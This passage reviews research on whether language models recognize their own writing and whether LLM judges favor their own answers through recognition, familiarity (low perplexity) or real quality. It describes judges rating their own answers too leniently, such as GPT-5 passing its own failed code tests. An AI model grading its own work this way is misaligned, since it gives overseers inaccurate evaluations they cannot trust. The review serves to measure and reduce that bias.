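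To check this, G. replaced the assistant with each of the 22 characters in turn. For seven of the eight most distinctive judges, the assistant was among the three best of the 23 comparisons. For judges that resembled the assistant, the assistant ranked between 15th and 22nd. G. found no standard alternative for the assistant itself, and the base model didn't work as one either. This gap is serious because people who ask a chatbot about an essay are normally talking to the assistant.

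G. calls the likelihood-ratio explanation speculative, and no experiment shows that the model calculates such a ratio. There is some causal evidence for a looser connection between token probabilities and claims of authorship. Llama correctly judged whether it had written a summary 90% of the time, on 20 of its own and 20 by humans. Shifting its early-layer activations along a direction related to entropy could make it claim or deny writing nearly every summary. But this affected its answers for human and machine summaries alike, so it changed the model's general readiness to claim authorship. Altering only the activations at the summary's own tokens never made the model claim the human summaries, and shifting them in either direction made it stop claiming its own.

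All these results come from one model and short news summaries. They are also hard to reconcile with the prefill experiment, in which the entropy and surprisal directions had no effect on the verdict. But the two questions are different, and a model may answer them in different ways.

### Information that the answer leaves out

A model's activations can contain good evidence of authorship even if its answers don't use it. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) had four models summarize BBC news articles in one or two sentences. For each model, they trained a simple classifier that used the model's average activations while reading a summary to tell its own summaries from human ones. The table compares the classifier's AUROC with that of the model's perplexity, with and without the original prompt.

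| Model | Activations, with prompt | Perplexity, with prompt | Activations, no prompt | Perplexity, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.52 |

With the prompt, perplexity was almost as good as the classifier. Without the prompt, it was close to guessing for the three Llama models and worse than guessing for Ministral, because human summaries usually had lower perplexity under Ministral than its own summaries did. If Ministral had judged authorship by low perplexity alone, it would therefore have tended to label the journalists' summaries as its own and reject the ones it wrote. Ardoin and colleagues suggest that Ministral may have seen some of the BBC summaries in training.

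The classifiers needed labelled examples, so their success shows what someone can extract from the activations, which may be more than the model uses when it answers. They also had to distinguish each model's summaries only from human ones, so they might have accepted another chatbot's summaries as readily as the model's own.

In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) directly compared models' activations with their explicit answers, and included text by other models. The three models, each with 8 billion parameters, averaged 39%, 49% and 49% accuracy when asked whether they had written a single text. The activations for a model's own texts formed a group fairly distinct from those for texts by people and other models. The researchers used a classifier based on this difference to identify the author, then edited the activations so that the model gave the matching answer. Accuracy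 rose to 83%, 66% and 88%, but the classifier was now making the decision.

### Ten models that mostly failed

Several of these experiments asked models to tell their own writing from a person's. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, could tell their own writing from that of the other nine. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. All ten then judged every text, first saying whether they had written it and then choosing its author from a list.

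On the yes-or-no question, the models averaged 82% accuracy for the short texts and 72% for the long ones. Always answering "no" would have scored 90%, because each model had written only a tenth of the texts. GPT-5, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen almost never answered yes, while GLM answered yes for nearly half of the texts.

A model that scores below 90% may still be able to recognize its own text. For example, a model that said yes to 40% of its own texts and 15% of the others would have an accuracy of 80.5%, but it would still be about 2.7 times as likely to say yes to a text it wrote as to one it didn't. The second task gives clearer evidence of failure. When the models chose from the list of ten, they were right between 10% and 11% of the time, about the same as the 10% expected from guessing. Only four or five of the ten ever named themselves.

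When choosing a text's author from a list, the models mostly picked famous names. GPT and Claude models had written 40% of the texts but received 94% of the choices for short texts and 98% for long ones. In their written reasoning, the models linked good writing with OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-5 sometimes rejected "gpt-5" on the grounds that no such model had been released. Choosing from a list therefore tests both whether a style seems like the model's own and whether the model can connect that style with a name.

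A newly released model has had little chance to learn that connection from its training data. Models also identify human writers much more accurately when they know them well. Desai and colleagues had models rate from 0 to 3 how well they knew various writers. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon correctly named the author of 58% to 61% of texts by writers they rated 3, but only 1% to 4% of texts by writers they rated 0.

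Models can do better when the question doesn't involve names. Zhu, Bassman and colleagues, in *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, gave each of six leading models stories it had written, in which a model had altered one part. The models located the altered part more often than chance, though success varied greatly between pairs of models. A model could do this by noticing a change in style, without recognizing the rest of the story as its own.

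In a later study of computer code, *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) corrected for models' general tendency to say yes. They averaged how often a model said yes to its own programs and how often it said no to other models' programs, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. Five models scored between 49% and 58% on three sets of programming problems.

When the models chose between two programs, they usually picked the longer one. Across 14 pairings, a model's accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often its own program was the longer one. DeepSeek-V3, which wrote short programs, picked its own only about 30% of the time. After the researchers removed comments and standardized variable names and formatting, ten of twelve results were no better than chance. A trained classifier could still identify the author of most programs, so the code contained evidence that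 the models weren't using.

Even with the best of the single-program scores, a model's claim that it wrote a text would be weak evidence. If a model answers "yes" for 58% of its own texts and 42% of others, a "yes" has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. It would raise a 5% prior probability that the model wrote the text to about 7%.

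## Do judges prefer their own answers because they find them familiar?

Companies and researchers often use a language model as a judge, asking it to rate answers or to pick the better of two. A judge shows self-preference if it rates its own answers higher than an independent standard, such as human votes or a program that checks whether an answer is correct, would justify. One proposed cause is familiarity. A model's own text usually has low perplexity under its own probabilities, so a judge that favors predictable text will tend to favor its own.

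Several studies have found that judges favor predictable text, which could explain part of their self-preference. But some self-preference remains when researchers compare answers of similar perplexity, and some apparent self-preference is a good model correctly giving its own good answers high ratings.

### Three explanations

According to the recognition account, a judge favors its own answers because it recognizes them as its own. According to the familiarity account, it favors any text that it finds probable, whoever wrote it. According to the quality account, its answers really are better, and a fair judge would choose them too. A study without a good independent standard of quality may wrongly count these deserved wins as self-preference.

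The accounts make different predictions about which answer the judge will pick.

| The judge compares | Recognition | Familiarity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own answer and another model's, equally good and equally predictable | Its own | No preference | No preference |
| Two equally good answers by other models, one more predictable | No preference | The more predictable one | No preference |
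| Its own answer and a better one by another model, equally predictable | Its own, too often | The better one | The better one |

More than one explanation can be true of the same judge. If judges recognized their own text by its low surprisal, comparing answers of equal perplexity would remove the effects of both recognition and familiarity, making the two hard to separate. Llama 3's claims of authorship hardly varied with perplexity, so explicit recognition is less likely to work this way, though a model may react to its own text without being able to say that it wrote it.

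### Evidence for recognition

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 7B Chat summarize news articles from two collections. Each model then read pairs of summaries, one of its own and one by a person or another model. In one task it had to choose the better summary, and in the other the one it had written. Switching the order of the summaries reversed GPT-4's preference in 25% of pairs and Llama 2's in 89%, so the researchers averaged the models' confidence over both orders.

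GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to recognize their own summaries raised their accuracy above 90%. Versions that were better at recognizing their own summaries also preferred them more strongly, and the relationship was roughly linear. Across individual pairs, GPT-3.5's confidence that it had written a summary also correlated with its confidence that the summary was the better one, with a rank correlation of about 0.4 before any fine-tuning.

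Fine-tuning might have changed both self-recognition and self-preference for some unrelated reason. To check this, the researchers trained other versions to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, and still others to answer "1" every time or at random. These versions showed the same linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference. Panickssery and colleagues consider this evidence of a causal link but acknowledge that it isn't proof. The authorship and quality questions both required an answer of "1" or "2" about the same kind of pair, so training on one question could also have changed the answers to the other, even if the model didn't recognize its own text.

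The study had no human ratings of the summaries, but it found indirect evidence against the idea that judges prefer their own summaries because they are better. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's with probability 0.7, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own to GPT-4's with probability 0.6. If both judges applied the same standard of quality, the two probabilities would add to 1, but here they add to 1.3. The study's actual sums also exceeded 1, so at least one judge in each pair was favoring its own summaries for some other reason.

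Familiarity could be that reason. The models wrote their summaries at temperature zero, which would make each summary especially predictable to the model that wrote it. The researchers didn't compare summaries of equal perplexity, so their results support recognition over quality as an explanation for the preference, but they don't support recognition over familiarity.

### Evidence for familiarity

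Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured the judges' preferences against human votes. Their dataset has 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question, read answers from two models and vote for the better one. Eight of the models that had written answers also served as judges: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Vicuna-13B, Vicuna-7B, Koala-13B, oasst-pythia-12B, dolly-v2-12B and StableLM-tuned-alpha-7B. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged its scores.

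They defined a judge's bias as the difference between two rates of agreement with people:

bias = P(judge picks its own answer | people picked it) − P(judge picks the other answer | people picked that one)

A judge that agrees with people equally often in both cases has a bias of zero. The table gives the numbers for GPT-4.

| | GPT-4 picked its own answer | GPT-4 picked the other answer |
|---|---|---|
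| People picked GPT-4's answer | 1,852 | 108 |
| People picked the other answer | 160 | 118 |

GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they had picked its answer and 42.5% of the time when they hadn't. The difference gives it a bias score of 0.520, the highest of the eight judges. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B also had a clear bias. The other five scores were close to zero, and three of those were slightly negative, meaning those judges underrated their own answers.

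The figure of 0.520 overstates how far GPT-4 departed from human opinion. GPT-4 picked its own answer in 90% of these pairs, and people picked it in 88%. By this formula, a judge that chose GPT-4's answer at random 88% of the time would have a bias of about 0.75. However, GPT-4 often picked its own answer in the minority of pairs where people preferred the other one.

To test familiarity, Wataoka and colleagues turned to the six open models, since GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't give them the necessary probabilities. The test had four steps:

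1. Calculate the perplexity of both answers under the judge, given the user's question.
2. Sort the pairs into bins by the difference between the two perplexities.
3. In each bin, compare how often the judge picked answer A with how often people did.
4. Repeat the comparison separately for pairs in which the judge had written answer A and pairs in which it had written neither answer.

Suppose in a bin where A is much more predictable than B, people pick A 55% of the time, and the judge picks A 70% of the time when another model wrote it. The judge then favors predictable text more than people do. If the judge also picks A 70% of the time when it wrote A itself, authorship has no additional effect. If that rate is 80%, familiarity can't be the whole explanation.

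Most of the judges picked the more predictable answer more often. StableLM was an exception, and the paper is inconsistent about whether dolly was another. Vicuna-13B, Vicuna-7B, Koala-13B and oasst-pythia-12B showed this tendency more strongly than people did. These four judges also picked their own answers about as often as other models' answers in the same bin, whereas dolly and StableLM did not. All six models had lower average perplexity on their own answers. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that self-preference may exist because judges prefer familiar text.

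They later added judges from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, including Llama 3.1. All of these judges depended on perplexity more than people did. But Chatbot Arena had no human votes on those models' answers, so the Llama judges rated only text by other models. Their results support the claim that judges favor predictable text, but don't show whether that explains how judges treat their own answers.

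### How much the perplexity result explains

The perplexity test did not include the judge with the largest bias. Of the six judges it did include, only Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B had a clear bias. The finding that authorship had no additional effect is therefore informative mainly for those two, because the others showed little self-preference to explain. The original judges also date from 2023 or earlier and are much weaker than current models.

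Sorting answers by perplexity doesn't show that perplexity caused the verdicts. An off-topic answer may have high perplexity and also be bad. Comparing the judge's verdicts with people's verdicts on answers in the same perplexity bin accounts for faults that both penalize, but the judge may favor a feature such as polite phrasing or a numbered list more than people do. If that feature also makes text more predictable, perplexity will correlate with the judge's verdicts even if it doesn't affect them.

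One example in the paper suggests that style may explain the preference. When a user asked for a list of blue items, GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 Turbo went straight to the list. People and GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the direct answer, and GPT-4 preferred its own. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that advanced models may choose between similarly good answers by how well each follows the model's own policies. Such a judge would favor an answer in its own style even if it didn't recognize the answer as its own. The answer would probably also have low perplexity, so this explanation is easy to confuse with familiarity.

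*Beyond the Surface* (2025) treats style as a possible cause of self-preference on open-ended tasks and tries to reduce the bias by changing either the style of the answers or the data used in the later stages of training. Either change could also alter perplexity. A judge trained on the same conversations as another model may assign high probability to that model's text and also favor the same kinds of answers.

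### Overlooking mistakes in familiar answers

A stricter test uses answers that are definitely wrong. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied judges that check an answer against a rubric, a list of separate requirements, and mark each one as met or not. They used 12 models both to write answers and to judge them, on three benchmarks:

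- IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas.
- LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and each rubric item is a test that the submitted program passes or fails.
- HealthBench has medical conversations with rubrics written by people, many of them matters of opinion. Its standard in this study was a majority vote of five judges.

The researchers first calculated how often a judge marked a failed requirement as met. They then divided that rate for the judge's own answers by its average rate for models from other families:

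self-preference ratio = error rate on its own failures / average error rate on unrelated models' failures

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, even for a lenient judge, because leniency raises both rates. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's programs failed 337 tests, and GPT-5 marked 128 of those tests (38%) as passed. For unrelated models' programs, its average rate of this error was 1.9%. The ratio was about 20, by far the highest in the study.

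Better quality can't directly explain this, since all the programs had failed these tests. But a strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues tried to allow for that by comparing GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both models' programs had failed. The ratio was still 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1 against GPT-OSS-120B and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B. One model's mistakes could still be harder to spot than the other's on the same test, but some of GPT-5's self-preference probably remains after allowing for difficulty.

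To test whether familiarity explains the preference, the researchers calculated the perplexity of every answer under each of the nine open-weight judges and divided each judge's values into quartiles. Within the lowest quartile, which contains the most predictable answers, they compared the judge's own answers with other models' answers. They also asked each judge whether it had written each answer, then calculated the ratio separately for the judge's answers that it identified as its own and those it didn't.

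| Benchmark | Ratio in the lowest-perplexity quartile | Ratio when the judge claimed the answer | Ratio when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

If familiarity explained all the self-preference, every value in the first column would be 1. On LiveCodeBench the value is clearly higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.61. On HealthBench it is barely above 1. On IFEval the interval includes 1, so there is no sign of self-preference among the most predictable answers, which is consistent with the familiarity explanation.

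Judges' own answers rarely fell in the upper quartiles, so the results there can't answer the question. In the third quartile on LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 17.6, with an interval from 0 to 44. Even in the lowest quartile, perplexity is held only roughly fixed. If a judge's own programs were mostly near the bottom of that quartile and other models' programs near the top, familiarity could still produce a ratio above 1. The LiveCodeBench result may also depend heavily on GPT-OSS-120B, which had an overall ratio of 5.97, while the other eight open judges had ratios from 0.83 to 2.21. GPT-5 isn't included because its probabilities are hidden.

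The LiveCodeBench results favor the recognition account. Judges were too lenient toward their own programs when they claimed to have written them. They were stricter toward their own programs that they didn't claim than toward other models' programs. But a judge might claim a program because it judges it correct, in which case the favorable opinion would come before the recognition.

Length is another possible common cause. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio for all 12 judges rose from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of their own answers to 5.32 for the longest. Barkhordar and Thapa found that models asked to pick their own program usually pick the longer one. Judges could therefore be more likely to claim a long program as their own and also find it harder to check, which would link recognition to leniency even if neither caused the other.

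### Models from the same family

Judges also favor answers from models related to them, and this can't be because they literally recognize their own writing. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used models from four open families, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. In 9,312 judgments, judges from every family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, but no judge saw an answer it had written.

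The study shows how easily differences in quality can look like bias. Of the four families, Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi wrote the weakest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.160 more support than it gave the other families' answers, while the Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.004 less. If we ignored quality, Qwen would look strongly biased and Yi wouldn't.

Awuni and colleagues removed this effect by comparing different judges on the same family's answers. Qwen's answers received 0.620 from the Qwen judge and an average of 0.544 from the other three. Yi's received 0.497 from the Yi judge and an average of 0.421 from the others. The difference is 7.6 percentage points in both cases. All four families' answers received more support from their own judge than from the others, by an average of 6.7 points.

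The judges found answers from their own family much more predictable, with a log-perplexity of 0.69 nats, compared with 1.38 for other families' answers (perplexities of about 2 and 4). In a regression that controlled for quality, length and other features, a shared family raised the odds that the judge would support an answer by about 35%. When the regression also included the difference in predictability between the two answers, the increase fell to about 12%. This was a 61% reduction in the family effect on the log-odds scale, and the remaining effect was still statistically significant.

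This is the best evidence here that familiarity accounts for much of such a preference, but it is only an association. A shared style could make an answer both more predictable and more attractive to the judge. The remaining 12% could be a separate effect of family or a result of imperfect measurement, since the researchers calculated predictability from only the first 400 characters of each answer.

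Quality is a less likely explanation for the family effect. On a subset of pairs with blind human ratings, adding those ratings to the regression didn't reduce the effect. This test isn't strong, because the two raters agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs.

### Perplexity and language

If judges mainly follow familiarity, perplexity should also explain their other biases, such as a preference for English. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges a right and a wrong answer to the same multiple-choice question, one in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. They told the judges to ignore the language. When the question was in English, most judges still tended to prefer the English answer, whether or not it was right.

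An answer can have high perplexity just because the judge would have worded it differently. To reduce this effect, the researchers had each judge answer the question. GPT-4.1 then rewrote both candidate answers in the style of the judge's response, and the researchers calculated perplexity only over the words that gave the answer.

For M-Prometheus-14B, a model built for judging in many languages, the difference in log-perplexity between the two answers was only modestly correlated with the strength of the judge's preference. In comparisons of English and Chinese, the correlation was between about −0.3 and −0.4, with lower perplexity going with stronger preference. Squaring the correlation shows that a linear fit based on perplexity could account for only about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference.

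Language also affected the judge's choice independently of perplexity. At the same difference in perplexity, M-Prometheus was more likely to pick an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one. The part of the preference that perplexity couldn't explain was largest for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and much smaller for Chinese.

Familiarity could still affect judges' choices despite the low correlation. One of the two answers was always wrong, so a competent judge had a better basis for choosing than familiarity. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that their perplexity values are noisy, which could make perplexity look less important than it is. The study fits a version of the familiarity account in which predictability is one influence among several. It doesn't show how judges treat their own answers, because it didn't vary who wrote the answers.

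### Good answers and weak judges

Some apparent self-preference is only poor judgment. Suppose a judge picks its own answer in 30% of the pairs where that answer is worse. If it also picks another model's worse answer 27% of the time on equally hard questions, only 3 of the 30 percentage points are due to the judge having written the answer.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) makes a correction of this kind over 37,448 pairs of answers, and only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control baseline. This excess was concentrated in certain tasks, including translation, following instructions and questions about language understanding. If the same correction applies to older results, including GPT-4's score of 0.520, there is much less self-preference for recognition and familiarity to explain than the original figures suggest.

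*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed the models' own wording. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences, and did this 30 times. The models then rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had made each one.

Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, and GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.86 points higher. But nearly all the judges rated Kimi's selections highly. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's selections, the researchers found that judges favored their own selections by an average of 0.003 points. This figure excludes two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. Including them raised the average to 0.18 points, but a further analysis of all ten judges,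 which let the effect vary from judge to judge, found no significant self-preference.

The quality account therefore explains the large gaps in this experiment. The selections did contain information about their source, since a simple classifier identified the right model 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. The judges either didn't detect that information or didn't use it. But no selection contained a model's own phrasing, so this result would also be expected if self-preference normally depends on wording, either because the wording is familiar or because the judge recognizes its style.

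### Changing only the label

Chae and colleagues then told the judges who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. They used pairs of selections, one by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had rated about equally when it didn't know the source. The prompt described each selection as either the judge's own or the work of another, unnamed language model.

Judges gave selections an average of about 4.9 points when these were labelled as their own and about 4.5 when they were labelled as another model's, regardless of who had actually made them. All ten judges gave higher ratings under the "own" label. Compared with the earlier ratings, the "own" label raised scores and the other label lowered them.

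The same selection received two different ratings, and neither familiarity nor quality can explain the difference. The experiment supports the recognition account's claim that information about authorship can change a verdict. There is weaker evidence for its other claim, that judges get this information from the text alone. Panickssery and colleagues got less consistent results with labels. Swapping the labels reversed the preferences of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in one collection of articles, but had no clear effect in the other collection or on Llama 2.

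Labels may matter most when a model reviews its own earlier message in a conversation. Li and colleagues found that placing a text in the assistant role can be enough to make some models claim they wrote it.

### Changing predictability but not content

A direct test of familiarity would make an answer more or less predictable to the judge without changing what it says or how good it is. Awuni and colleagues call for such an experiment. Panickssery and colleagues propose a related one: paraphrasing a model's text so that the model can't recognize it, then checking whether its preference for the text disappears.

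Paraphrasing alone wouldn't separate the two accounts. If someone rewrites "The kettle is boiling." as "That is the kettle, which is boiling.", the new version is probably less predictable to the model that wrote the original and harder for it to recognize. A fall in preference would fit both accounts, and could also reflect lower quality, because the new sentence is clumsier. Translation changes an answer's perplexity while keeping most of its meaning, but Zhou and colleagues' results show that language can affect the judge's verdict in other ways.

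Quality would be easier to control with computer code, because renaming a program's variables changes its perplexity but not which tests it passes. A researcher could rename the variables in another model's program to make it more predictable to the judge, then ask the judge to rate both versions and say whether it wrote each one. If the judge rated the more predictable version higher but didn't claim authorship of it more often, that would be good evidence for the familiarity explanation. If the rating rose only when the judge also claimed authorship, recognition would be the better explanation.

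### Reducing the bias

The remedy depends on why judges prefer their own answers. If recognition is the cause, removing labels and disguising the writer's style would help. If familiarity is the cause, Wataoka and colleagues suggest giving a judge's vote less weight on answers it finds very predictable. If judges prefer their own answers because those answers are better, correcting for self-preference would make the ratings less accurate.

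Judges from several model families can be used together without knowing why each prefers its own answers. In Pombal and colleagues' tests on LiveCodeBench, a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the ratio for GPT-5's programs from about 20 to 4.2. The vote was still too lenient toward those programs, partly because judges from different developers tend to make the same mistakes. More reasoning before the verdict didn't help on IFEval, where Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio rose from 0.98 at its default setting to 1.63 at high effort, although its accuracy improved.
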